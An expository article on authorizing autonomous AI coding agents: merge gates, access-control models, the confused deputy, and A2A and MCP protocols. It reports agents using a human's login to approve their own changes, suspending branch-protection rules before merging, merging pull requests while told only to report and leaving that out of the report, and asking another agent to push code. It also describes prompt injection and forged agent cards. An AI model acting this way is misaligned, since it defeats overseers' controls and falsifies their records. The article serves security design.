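# Authorization for autonomous development agents beyond the merge gate: agent messages, knowledge-base queries and infrastructure changes

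## What a merge gate checks and which agent actions it misses

A development agent is an AI system that plans and carries out software work by calling tools, with little or no step-by-step human direction. Given a ticket that describes a fault, it can read the code, write a fix, run the tests and submit the result for review. Anthropic's Claude models write about 80% of the code that enters the company's codebase, according to Clinton's *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*.

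Software teams mostly control autonomous development agents with the merge gate, a safeguard first built for human developers. It lets a code change into a protected branch only after required approvals and automated checks. Authorization concerns who may do what to which resource, and the merge gate covers it only for these code changes. Agents now also send requests to other agents, search company documents, and create or delete servers and databases, none of which has to pass through a merge. The merge is one of several governance surfaces, which are points where someone could permit, refuse or record an agent's action.

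### One merge, step by step

Programmers keep their code in a repository, which stores every saved revision, or commit. They work on branches, which are parallel lines of commits. One branch, usually called main, holds the version the company builds its product from. A pull request proposes merging one branch into another, and it shows the changed lines, comments, reviews and test results in one place.

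According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, an administrator can protect a branch with rules that require approvals from a set number of reviewers with write permission and name checks, usually automated test runs, that must not fail. An optional setting discards an approval when later commits change what the reviewer approved. If someone tries to merge a pull request that a reviewer has rejected, GitHub blocks the merge and returns an error. By default, the rules do not bind administrators, so they also do not bind agents that work through administrators' accounts.

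*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a typical merge at Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. An engineer's account opened a pull request with 922 changed lines, and markers on its four commits recorded an agent's involvement. The required check passed on the latest commit. A script then updated the branch with changes from main, which created a new final commit, so the earlier check result no longer covered the code to be merged. A reviewer's account approved the new commit, the check ran on it and passed, and the technical lead's account merged the change 0.7 minutes later. GitHub recorded the author's account, the approving account, the commit approved, the check result and the time of the merge.

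The merge gate ties an approval and a test result to one exact revision. It cannot verify that the approver read the change, and the approver may not be a person. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announces a setting, off by default, that counts an approval from GitHub's own AI reviewer toward the required number of approvals.

A change can have effects before it reaches the merge gate, because automated checks run its code in workflows that may hold access tokens and secrets. When GitHub's coding agent wrote the change, a person must by default approve the run first. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that administrators have been able to waive this approval since March 2026. If they do, code that no one has reviewed can run in a workflow that holds live credentials.

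### Who is asking, and what they may do

In computer security, a principal is a person, agent or service whose identity a system uses to decide what to allow. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls the principal "the unit of accountability in a computer system". It uses the term "protection group" for a principal that several individuals use. A login that an engineer shares with a dozen agent sessions closely resembles a protection group.

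Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines what they may do. The two are easy to confuse when an agent signs its commits. GitHub's cloud agent now cryptographically signs each commit, which confirms that the agent made it and that nobody has tampered with it since, but not that the agent was authorized to change that file. Signing has also given the agent access to more repositories. According to GitHub's *Copilot cloud agent signs its commits* (2026), it can now work in those that require signed commits, which previously blocked it.

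A permission is one specific operation, on one resource or class of resources, that a policy allows. The scope of a grant is its stated limits, such as which resources and operations it covers and for how long. Authority is wider than either and includes every resource a principal can reach and every effect it can produce, directly or through others. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, gives the example of a file that Alice may read and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. Alan Karp made the same point about services in the mailing-list discussion that Nicol (2026) opened in *Permity*. A program with permission to call a service has authority over whatever database the service updates in response. Karp added that this authority changes whenever the service's behaviour changes, even if the permission stays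 the same. This is awkward for AI agents because a new model version can suddenly change an agent's behaviour without any change to its access settings.

An enforcement point is a component that checks an action against policy and can block it, as GitHub's server does for pushes to a protected branch. A sentence in an agent's instructions is not an enforcement point, because it can't stop the agent from acting against it. Access-control policies can be based on roles, attributes or capabilities, among other forms, but they take effect only where some component enforces them.

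Standards bodies are still working out how this vocabulary applies to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked industry separate questions about identifying, authenticating and authorizing agents, and listed software development and deployment as a possible test case. One question concerns the main difficulty, which is how to give an agent only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will need. They plan to end with a practical guide. In November 2026 the project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still listed its status as soliciting comments.

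### A slow report

Suppose a software company's customers complain that a report takes a minute to load. A development agent gets a ticket to speed it up. The agent finds that the report's query scans an entire table of orders, and it starts fixing the query.

First, the development agent messages a database agent run by another team and asks for an index, a lookup structure that lets the database find rows without reading the whole table. The development agent isn't allowed to alter the production database, but the database agent is, and it builds the index. Next, the development agent searches the company knowledge base to learn why the report works as it does. It needs to search because training doesn't cover this kind of information. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) lists deployment procedures, compliance policies and incident playbooks among the things a model cannot know about a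 company from its training. The search returns design notes and an incident write-up that names other customers. The agent then creates a replica, a copy of the production database, to time a new query on realistic data. Finally, it rewrites the query and opens a pull request.

| Act | When it takes effect | What remains if the reviewer rejects the pull request |
|---|---|---|
| Request to the database agent | When the database agent builds the index | An index in production, which takes up storage and adds work to each write |
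| Knowledge-base search | When the results reach the agent | Text the agent has read and may already have copied elsewhere |
| Creation of the replica | When the cloud provider carries out the request | A second copy of customer data, and its running cost |
| Code change | When the pull request merges | Nothing in main |

The reviewer sees a few lines of improved query code. The code may be very good, but it doesn't show that a copy of the customer database is now in a test environment. Rejecting the change doesn't delete that copy or undo anything else the agent did.

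A team can extend the gate to database changes and new cloud resources by requiring that they be defined in repository files, so that creating an index or a replica takes a pull request. This works only if the agent has no other way to make those changes. If it also holds a credential for the cloud provider's interface, or can message another agent that does, it can skip the pull request. The gate still can't cover the search, because reading a document produces no change to merge.

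A case similar to the message to the database agent has occurred in practice. Anthropic runs an agent that investigates production incidents. Clinton writes that it can create new documents, post in company channels and read production logs, but cannot change code. After a model upgrade, the agent, on its own initiative, sent a Slack message asking another Claude instance that could write code to push a fix. Its permission to post in channels had given it a possible route to changing code through another agent. A human review gate caught the attempt, as Anthropic had designed it to, because the request was for a code change. If the agent had asked for a database index instead, there would have been no pull request to stop. Clinton afterwards advised drawing the boundary "around access and actions" and counting an agent's access to other agents as part of what it can do.

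### What merge records reveal about who decided

Even for code, where the merge gate does apply, its records establish less than they seem to. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) traced 29,585 GitHub pull requests from opening to merge or closure, across five families of AI coding tools. More than nine in ten date from the middle two quarters of 2025, so the study reflects 2025 practice. For each pull request, it recorded who made the first commit and which account executed the merge. With three of the tools (Cursor, Devin and GitHub's Copilot), agents started at least 96% of the pull requests. Across all five, however, automation executed 54 merges, or 0.24% of all merges.

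Chung and Hassan then examined each of the 54 merges. In 33, a person had reviewed the change before a bot account merged it, so the bot only executed the merge. The other 21 had no recorded review. Someone may have set GitHub to merge automatically once the tests passed, or waived the rules for that merge, or an agent may have acted alone. The logs record who executed the merge but not who decided on it. Chung and Hassan treat the 21 as an upper limit on autonomous merging, but that limit holds only for agents with recognizable accounts. They classified accounts as human or agent by GitHub's account type and by name, so an agent that merged through an employee's login would have been counted as human.

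Practice has changed since then. Clinton reports that an internal Claude agent now merges more than half of Anthropic's code, though the company still requires human approval for whole codebases it ranks as higher risk. In established public repositories, Amplifying's *Autonomy* index found that 44.3% of agent pull requests merged in May and early June 2026 had no human reviewer. The index is still in preview, and the figure comes from a sample of 230. It also can't be combined with Chung and Hassan's figure to show a trend, because the index measures review and they counted who executed the merge.

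### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

Manji's study of Bashi AI identifies agent activity that account names alone would not show, because Manji, the startup's technical lead, had saved transcripts of the agent sessions. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of its security controls, and wanted GitHub's records to prove that someone other than the author had approved each change. Between 21 July and 16 October 2026, it merged 786 pull requests. Manji links 657 of them to agents, 229 by explicit markers and the rest by inference. The agents, all sessions of Anthropic's Claude Code, had no GitHub accounts of their own and used those of the three engineers. Manji's account could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection rules.

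To test the gate, Manji recomputed its results from GitHub's records without relying on GitHub's own enforcement. A merge passed if, before it happened, an account other than the author's had approved the exact final commit and the required check had started and finished successfully on that commit. Up to 27 September, while the team was still setting up its process, 103 of 391 merges met this standard. From 3 October, with enforcement permanently on, all 263 merges into main met it. Both counts exclude a bot that updates third-party code.

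Yet 71 of those 263 merges, 27%, rested only on an approval that an agent session had submitted through Manji's account. In 57 of the 71, the change itself also carried agent markers, so agents built the change and submitted the approval, while GitHub's record shows one employee approving another's work. Manji had made some of the 71 decisions personally and had a session pass them on, and had left others to sessions with orders to review the code adversarially. Nobody recorded which were which, so nobody can now tell which of the 71 a human decided. The other 192 merges rest on the two other engineers' accounts, but agents took part in reviews there too. One of those engineers told Manji that review agents read the code and draft the reviews, after which the engineer checks the findings and decides.

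The gate also covered only the main and production branches. On 14 October an agent merged seven linked pull requests into working branches in 58 seconds, six of them before the tests on their final commits had begun. So this broke no rule, and the combined change later went through the full gate before it was merged into main. But the history records all seven merges under the technical lead's name.

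Written instructions did little to fill such gaps. In August, Manji's team started an agent for research only and explicitly told it to report and take no action, but it merged two pull requests. The agent's report did not mention the merges, and the team discovered them through a routine query. Between 21 September and 8 October, the team turned mistakes of this kind into 45 standing corrections for later sessions to read. A technical mechanism fully backed 3 of these corrections and partly backed 7, while the other 35 were only written instructions.

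These findings may not generalize. They come from one startup with three engineers and one repository, and full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji directed the agents under study, chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers who answered the survey, and used Claude to help with the analysis and writing. A model also helped sort the 45 corrections, and no second person checked the sorting. There is no reason to expect the 27% figure to recur elsewhere, but the mechanism behind it doesn't depend on anything specific to Bashi AI. Any platform that records which account took an action will record an agent as a person when the agent uses that person's login.

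An account therefore does not identify who decided. Manji recommends separate accounts for agents, but these are not enough on GitHub, where the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews. The approval rule itself has to exclude agents' approvals. A team can list only people as code owners and require an owner's approval. Agents can then still comment and review, but their approvals no longer satisfy the gate. Manji adds that a record of the decision counts only if it comes through a channel that no agent can use.

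The other, more pressing lesson is that an agent should not hold credentials that can change its own controls. At Bashi AI, the login that let a session approve a change also let it suspend the approval rule, and sessions did so repeatedly. On 25 September, one session exempted administrators from the rule, and it and its helpers merged nine pull requests before restoring the rule about two hours later. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. From the next day, under a recorded emergency procedure, scripts lifted the rule for administrators before each merge and reimposed it straight after. Agent sessions made every branch-protection change that Manji found in the transcripts. Manji proposes that only people should be able to alter those settings. Three days after the study closed, Bashi AI's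 agents were still using the lead's account.

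## How access control grants permission and where agents strain it

Giving agents their own accounts would show which requests came from agents, but someone must still decide what each account may do. Most access control models predate AI agents. One request from the slow-report case is enough to compare them. Suppose an engineer called Maya assigned the ticket, and the development agent now requests the incident write-up that names other customers from the knowledge base.

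### Six ways to decide one request

An access control list names the principals who may use the write-up and what each may do with it. When the agent requests the write-up, the server finds the agent's entry on the list and returns the document if the entry allows reading. Unix files use a compact version, with separate read, write and execute permissions for the owner, a group and everyone else. A document's owner can easily see who has access and withdraw it by deleting a line, but finding everything the agent can reach would require reading every list in the company. A list also doesn't record why the agent wanted access, so an entry that Maya adds for this ticket will still work for the next one.

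Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to roles, and roles to principals. An administrator lets the role "report developer" read incident write-ups, then assigns that role to both Maya and the agent. This saves a lot of work when many people do the same job for years. But an agent's job can change with every ticket, so the administrator must either give it one role broad enough for all its tickets or keep creating narrow ones. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) points out that traditional RBAC cannot capture conditions such as the time or the type of device.

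Attribute-based access control (ABAC) applies rules to facts about the requester, the resource, the operation and the circumstances. A rule might let an agent read a write-up if the agent's ticket is open, the ticket and the write-up concern the same service, and the write-up names no customers. Under that rule, the server refuses a request for a write-up that names customers. ABAC suits agents better than roles do, because a rule can take the agent's ticket into account. But ABAC depends on accurate labels. If a write-up names customers and nobody has marked it as doing so, the same rule lets the agent read it.

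Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) stores links between people, groups and resources, and grants access if a suitable path of links connects the requester to the resource. If Maya belongs to the reports team, the team may view a folder, and the folder contains a write-up, then Maya may view the write-up. Google's Zanzibar, which makes these decisions across the company's services, stores each link as an object, a relation and a subject. The model handles nested groups and shared folders well, and when Maya leaves the team, an administrator removes one link and she loses all the access that depended on it. Plain links are poorly suited to conditions such as "until Friday". Ibrahim and Li use OpenFGA, an open-source system in the style of Zanzibar, where a link can count only while a condition holds.

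A capability is a permission that the requester carries. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder may use the object it names. Maya could give the agent a capability to read this one write-up, and the server would check the ticket without looking the agent up. The lecture slides *Confused Deputy* give the everyday example of a file descriptor, a program's handle to one open file. Capabilities are well suited to short tasks because they can be narrowly defined. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends that an agent's capability name the resource, the operation, limits on values, an expiry time, any approval it needs, and whether the agent may pass it on. But once a capability is issued, the document's owner can't easily tell who holds it or take it back unless the designers have added a way to track and cancel capabilities.

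OAuth 2.0 is a standard that lets an application act for a user without the user's password. Maya consents, an authorization server issues an access token with a scope and a limited lifetime, and the agent presents the token to the knowledge base. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to tools and data sources, bases its authorization on a later version, OAuth 2.1. But a scope often names only a kind of operation, such as reading documents, and not a particular document, so the knowledge base must still use one of the other methods to decide whether Maya may read this write-up. The token's contents also stay fixed if circumstances change, and the agent needs a further mechanism, such as token exchange, to pass part of the token's authority to another agent.

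A coarse scope can lose a limit that the user set. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The system records this limit but issues a credential that permits sending any mail. The mail service can correctly validate the credential and still deliver a different document to Bob.

### Least privilege and complete mediation

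Two principles from Saltzer and Schroeder apply whichever model a company chooses. Least privilege means every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit after a misuse. Complete mediation means the system should check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the requester's authority may have changed since.

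Common agent software checks less than this by default. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph and LlamaIndex, two families of libraries for building agents, and of Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All three let a developer limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks whether the values in a call are authorized. An agent that may issue refunds can therefore choose the amount and the recipient, within any limits the payment key imposes.

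Mellafe Zuvic then fed LangChain a fixed instruction, as if from a compromised model, to redirect a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. LangChain's default code carried it out on a mock payment system. ScopeGate, a checker that Mellafe Zuvic built, refused the same call because the account was not on the operator's approved list. It also refused all 29 unauthorized calls from a model that received the reason for each refusal and tried again. These results are good evidence for checking values when an operator can list the valid ones in advance, as with payout accounts. Such checks are harder to apply to a development agent, whose job includes finding out which table or document it needs.

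### The confused deputy

A system can check every access and still make the wrong decision if it checks the wrong principal's permission. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 paper by Hardy, describes a nearly true case at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Its staff had extended the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language, and had given it a license to write files in SYSX so that it could save those statistics. Users of the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output.

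The company kept its billing records in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write in SYSX, found that it could, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes, and none of them works. The compiler couldn't refuse to write to other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It couldn't refuse to write to SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to it. Blocking only the billing file would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The code that wrote debugging output was correct when written, and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler the license.

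According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the license, and no way to specify which one to use. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy concluded in favor of capabilities, with the compiler holding one for the statistics file and the user supplying another for the debugging output. A user who isn't allowed to write to the billing file would have no capability for that file to give the compiler.

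*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines the confused deputy by four conditions: a user lacks a privilege, a deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy uses the privilege as a consequence. This definition is too broad. Hardy's compiler meets all four conditions whenever it saves its statistics, which is what Tymshare wanted. The database agent in the slow-report case also meets them when it builds an index for the development agent. The definition leaves out whether the database team meant its agent to build indexes for such requesters, which determines whether this is a useful service or a security failure.

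The database agent may not be able to judge this. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the pattern also occurs outside AI, but agents built on language models are particularly susceptible because developers generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. That is a strong reason to have an enforcement point outside the model make the decision.

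### The intersection rule

The usual rule for an agent that acts for a person allows only what four separate sets of permissions all include:

effective permission = user's permissions ∩ agent's permissions ∩ task scope ∩ organization policy

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, the part that sets have in common. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to a whole chain of principals who delegate to one another. In the slow-report case, the permissions might look like this:

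| Operation | Maya | Agent | Task scope | Company policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the incident write-up | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read another team's server logs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Merge a change into main | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
| Edit the payments code | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Refused |
| Copy production data to a test environment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |

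Each refusal depends on a single column. If the agent works through Maya's account, only her column counts, and three of the four refusals disappear. The agent can then merge its own change, edit the payments code and copy the customer data. The company may well forbid agents to make such copies, but the cloud provider can't apply that rule to a request that appears to come from Maya. The provider's log will also show her name, as GitHub's records showed the name of the technical lead at Bashi AI.

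The opposite mistake is to check only the agent's column. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent to show everyone's salary. The employee is not allowed to open the human resources database, but the agent is, for administrative work. If the agent runs the query, the employee gets the salaries. In the table, the same mistake would give Maya the other team's logs.

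The rule suits an agent that acts for a person, but it is too strict for a service that has its own duties. It would have stopped Hardy's compiler from saving its statistics, because the user had no permission to write that file. It would also stop the database agent from building any index for Maya. Such a service needs its own authority and a separate decision about who may ask it to use that authority. The rule can also be too loose, because it limits permissions but not wider authority. Sending a message to the database agent might pass all four columns, even though it leads to a change in production.

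### Three difficulties, old and new

The task-scope column is the hardest to fill in. In a November 2026 survey, Zhou and Zhang identify three difficulties that distinguish agents from conventional distributed systems, and all three make it hard to set the scope once and rely on it.

An agent's plan is often incomplete when someone grants it authority. When Maya assigns the ticket, nobody knows that the agent will need an incident write-up or a copy of the database. A human engineer would also discover what the ticket required while working on it, but this old problem is much newer in software. A conventional program's code fixes which services it can call, so its developers can work out the permissions before they run it.

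Zhou and Zhang suggest applying least privilege to the choice of plan. The agent should first look for a plan that does the job well enough with the permissions already granted. For the slow report, one plan times the new query on a copy of the customer database, and another times it on the same number of artificial orders. Even a perfect calculation of the first plan's minimum permissions would include copying the database, although the ticket may not require it. If the artificial data is unrepresentative, the agent can then ask for more access. Zhou and Zhang also propose that users first authorize limited exploration so that the agent can learn enough to compare plans.

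Retrieved information may rightly influence an agent's decision without having the authority to permit an action. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an agent to send a report to a partner's contact, and a trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice. The directory provides evidence about a choice the user has already permitted. If a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob, following it would be a new disclosure, which only someone with the right authority can approve. Restricting the format of an answer does not help, because a source limited to "yes" or "no" can still cause a leak if it is asked whether a draft is approved for release and has no authority to approve anything.

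A prompt injection is text in the material an agent reads that the agent takes as an instruction. The structure of the problem is at least as old as Hardy's compiler at Tymshare, where a file name from a user directed authority that the user lacked. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a variant of the confused deputy, and say that none of the security principles in their review is new. But much more of the input is now dangerous, because any sentence in any document can alter an agent's plan, whereas the danger to the compiler came through one field that held a file name. Surapani and colleagues therefore propose tracking, at every tool call, both who passed authority to whom and where the content behind the call came from. Ordinary access control mostly tracks only the first.

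Work can also continue after the conditions of its approval have changed. Maya may close the ticket while another agent is still testing queries for it. Saltzer and Schroeder described this dilemma in 1975. When an owner withdraws access to a file that someone is using, letting the user finish may be unacceptable, but cutting the user off may cause severe disruption. For long chains of agents, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends that withdrawing a permission interrupt the agents already at work, because a check at the start of the task will miss a later withdrawal.

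Retries add a complication more specific to agents. Suppose the agent asks the cloud provider for a replica and the request times out. The provider may or may not have created it. Conventional software has long handled this by repeating the request with the same identifier, so that the provider can recognize the duplicate. This remedy assumes that the second attempt is the same as the first, but an agent may make a new plan instead. Zhou and Zhang note that it may change the details, split the request or switch to another tool. The provider then has no matching identifier, and the company can end up with two copies of its customer data from one approval.

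### AC4A: permissions on resources

The intersection rule also requires permissions precise enough to compare. A company might expose its orders table through three routes: a query tool, an export tool and a web page. If it sets limits route by route, it must repeat them for each one, including any added later. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches the permission to the resource, so one grant applies to every route that developers have connected to the system.

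Each application arranges its resources in a tree. A calendar, for example, divides into years, months and days. A permission pairs part of the tree with an action, such as reading June 2026, and covers everything below that point. AC4A intercepts each call an agent makes, and a function that the application's developer supplies works out which permissions the call needs, given its actual values. AC4A then subtracts the permissions the agent holds from those the call needs, one at a time, and blocks the call if any remain. If the agent asks to read January and February but may read only January, February remains and AC4A blocks the call. It runs the comparison separately for each action, so permission to read never counts as permission to create.

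Sharma and Grossman demonstrate this on a flight booking. An agent with permission to read June 2026 in the user's calendar could find a free date, but AC4A blocked it from reading July or adding an event on 29 June. AC4A also required the user's permission before the agent could book a particular flight, and again before it could read the user's credit card. For agents that use a web browser, AC4A covers the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it.

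The safety condition that Sharma and Grossman state for the subtraction is too weak. They write that the check is safe as long as the subtraction never returns resources outside the original need, but a function that always returned nothing would satisfy that condition, and AC4A would then approve every request. The function must also never drop a part of the need that no permission covers. AC4A depends just as much on the developer's code correctly reporting what each call touches. If a calendar call reads up to mid-February but the code reports only January, a permission for January is enough to get the February events. Sharma and Grossman consider writing and maintaining these mappings the system's most significant practical limitation.

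AC4A also leaves open what to grant and for how long. Its permissions last until someone removes them, so an agent that received write access to change one event could later delete another on the same date. When AC4A blocks a call, users can have the agent ask for permission, find a workaround or propose a permission for approval. Another setting, which Sharma and Grossman call "YOLO" and describe as not secure, lets a language model grant the missing permission automatically. The case studies show AC4A enforcing the permissions it receives, but they don't measure how often developers get the mappings wrong or how often blocked calls stop an agent from finishing its work.

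### "Overlaying Governance": delegation added to existing rules

With AC4A, someone has to write permissions for the agent. Ibrahim and Li, at Huawei, instead derive the agent's access from rules that a company already has for its staff. They start with a relationship graph like Zanzibar's and add agents, sessions and scopes. A user delegates to an agent through a link that can have conditions, such as an expiry time, and the agent can delegate to other agents. A session records that an agent is at work, and the session's scope identifies the part of the company that the work belongs to, such as the web department.

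An agent may then view a folder only if it has an active session in the folder's scope and a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may view the folder. If Maya's delegation expires or the agent's session ends, the agent fails the next check. Ibrahim and Li prove that adding this layer leaves every person's existing access unchanged. They also prove that an agent gets access only when a person has that permission, a valid chain of delegations runs from that person to the agent, and there is an active session in a suitable scope.

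In their example, Alice delegates to a planning agent in a team of coding agents. The planning agent delegates document reading to one agent and repository work to another. A design document contains a malicious instruction to push code to production. The reading agent may try to follow it but has no permission to push, so the system blocks the attempt. In Ibrahim and Li's published rules, a delegation link doesn't specify an operation, so limiting the reading agent to reading requires a condition on the link or a separate scope. The malicious push can still happen if the reading agent repeats the instruction in its summary and the planning agent accepts it and asks the repository agent to push. That request passes the check because a valid delegation chain connects it to Alice. The framework limits which agents can act on a malicious document, but it doesn't establish that Alice wanted the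 result.

A more basic gap appears when an agent serves several people, because the check covers the agent, the operation and the resource, but not the person whose task the agent is doing. Suppose Maya and a payroll manager both delegate to the same agent, and it has active sessions for both. If Maya asks it for a payroll file, the system allows the request whether or not Maya may read the file, because someone who delegated to the agent may read it and the agent has a session in the right scope. The proof still holds, since it requires only that at least one person who delegated to the agent has permission. This is the same confused deputy problem, except that the agent's authority comes from two users rather than from a user and a license.

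Giving the agent a separate identity for each person or task would close this gap, and speed tests suggest that the added delay would be acceptable to companies. Ibrahim and Li generated artificial companies modelled on Google Drive and Slack, the largest with 1,000 users and about 786,000 links. With the new layer, the median permission check took less than 7 milliseconds. Average times rose more, to as much as 2.2 times those under the original rules, because some checks in the larger graphs were slow. Recording a new delegation and session took a median of less than 10 milliseconds.

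## What agent-to-agent protocols verify and what they leave open

When the development agent asks the database agent to create an index, it is requesting a change that it lacks the authority to make itself. The database agent has to establish who sent the request and then decide whether to carry it out. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that agents use to find one another and exchange tasks, helps a lot with identifying the sender but much less with deciding whether to carry out the request.

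Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a two-part guide for developers. IBM's Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) merged into it in August 2025. Version 1.0 was frozen on 12 March 2026, and version 1.0.1 followed in May. In August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP. More than 150 organizations support the protocol, according to the foundation's announcement, *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

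### A request for an index, step by step

The exchange starts with an Agent Card, a file that lists an agent's name, provider, network address, skills and accepted forms of authentication. The development agent can download the card from a fixed path on the database agent's domain, or get it from a registry or a configuration file. If it checks the server's certificate, as the A2A specification recommends, it can confirm that the card came from a server entitled to use that domain name, but not that the domain belongs to the database team. A2A has no standard registry for checking this, although the roadmap in the Linux Foundation's *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms* includes work on registries. For now, someone at the company has to supply the right address or keep a trusted list.

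The card's text also goes into the development agent's model, so a malicious card can carry a prompt injection. Ghumare describes a second attack, in which an attacker forges a trusted agent's card, changing only the address where clients send work.

A signature on the card protects against forgeries. The publisher converts the card to a standard form with fixed ordering and spacing, so that identical content always produces identical bytes, and then uses a private key to sign everything except the signature field. The development agent repeats the conversion and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed the address. But signing is optional in version 1.0, and the specification only recommends that clients verify a signature before they trust a card.

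A valid signature shows that whoever holds the private key published this exact description. The signature can include a link to the public key, so an attacker can forge a card that passes the check by signing it with a new key and linking to the matching public key. The development agent needs some other way to know whose keys to trust. Even with the right key, the signature doesn't show that the database agent is competent, honest or allowed to alter the orders table. The skills on the card are the publisher's own description, and the database team could switch the agent to a different model without changing the card or its signature.

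Next, the development agent checks the card for the credentials the database agent accepts. A card can require an API key, an OAuth token or a client certificate, among other options, with separate requirements for each skill. The database team might require an OAuth scope called "index:create" for building indexes. The card only lists these requirements, so the development agent must still obtain the credentials. The security fields are optional, so a card may declare no authentication.

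The development agent gets its credential outside A2A, in this case an OAuth token from the company's authorization server. The token might identify only Maya, only the development agent, both, or a service account that twenty agents share, and A2A works with any of these. The database agent can apply the intersection rule to Maya's permissions only if the company designs its tokens to identify her.

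The development agent then sends its credential with a message such as "Add an index on customer ID to the orders table". The database agent must authenticate the request and check whether the sender is authorized, but A2A leaves the authorization rules to the implementer. If the database agent accepts the work, it normally creates a task and returns the task's ID.

A2A has no standard field for the skill or operation the sender wants, as *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) points out. The paper comes from AGNTCY, an open-source project that builds identity software for agents. When an agent asks a database agent to create an index, the database agent's model has to work out the request from the text. An enforcement point in front of the database agent can check who sent the message, but it can't apply a rule such as "the reports team may create indexes but not delete them"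 without interpreting the text as well. The database agent can still refuse a sender outright, so AGNTCY's conclusion that an A2A hop currently "enforces nothing" is too strong.

While the database agent works, the development agent can request the task's status, keep a connection open for updates or register an address for notifications. The database agent must check each time that the caller is allowed to see the task, so knowing the task's ID isn't enough to get access. If the development agent loses its connection and resends the original request, A2A allows but doesn't require the database agent to use the message's ID to detect the duplicate.

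The database agent returns the result as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output, and the task's state changes to "completed". That state is only the agent's own report. A2A lets agents keep their tools and plans private, so the exchange doesn't confirm that the index exists or that the agent made no other changes. The task history is also a poor audit record, because the database agent chooses which messages to keep in it.

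These checks depend on software that is still being updated to match the specification. In June 2026, WildFly's *A2A Jakarta 1 0 0 CR2 is released* (2026) described the Java library's hook for task authorization as new, three months after version 1.0 of the specification made such checks mandatory. In July, Esoofally's *Apply A2A scope mappings correctly under custom prefixes* (2026) announced a fix that extended scope checks in the agent framework Agno to A2A addresses that developers had moved from their default location.

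### When a task pauses for authorization

Suppose the orders table is so large that company policy requires a person to approve the new index. The database agent sets the task's state to TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED and normally attaches an explanation. The development agent can ask Maya, contact someone else, negotiate or refuse. If it is working on an A2A task for another agent, it can pause that task in the same way, which passes the request up the chain until it reaches someone who can decide. Once the database agent has approval, it can resume without another message from the development agent.

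Version 0.2.1 of A2A already had this state for tasks that needed credentials for another system, although AGNTCY presents it as an addition in version 1.0. Version 1.0 explicitly includes human approval before a destructive action.

The A2A specification recommends sending a credential directly to the agent that needs it over a separate secure channel. If the credential travels inside A2A messages, every agent that relays it may be able to read it. A2A allows credentials in messages by prior arrangement, and a MuleSoft gateway policy reads an access token from the client's message.

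A2A standardizes how a task pauses for authorization, but it doesn't define the permission that lets the task resume. Under a working draft of the specification that AGNTCY quotes, pausing a task doesn't authorize anything, and a credential obtained during the pause doesn't automatically cover later messages on the same task. Implementers have to define what an approval covers, how long it lasts and how someone can withdraw it.

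### Why a tool call is easier to check

An MCP client calls a tool by name, whereas an A2A client can describe the work in ordinary prose. If the database team offered index creation as an MCP tool, the request would contain the tool's name, the table and the column. An enforcement point could then allow "create_index" and block "drop_table" without using a model to interpret the request.

MCP also has more detailed rules for tokens. In the July 2026 revision (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2026), a server that receives a request without a token refuses it and points the client to an authorization server. The client then asks for a token and names the MCP server where it will use it. The MCP server must reject any token meant for a different server, so a document server can't take the development agent's token and use it at the database server. The revision also forbids clients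 to reuse their registration credentials with a different authorization server.

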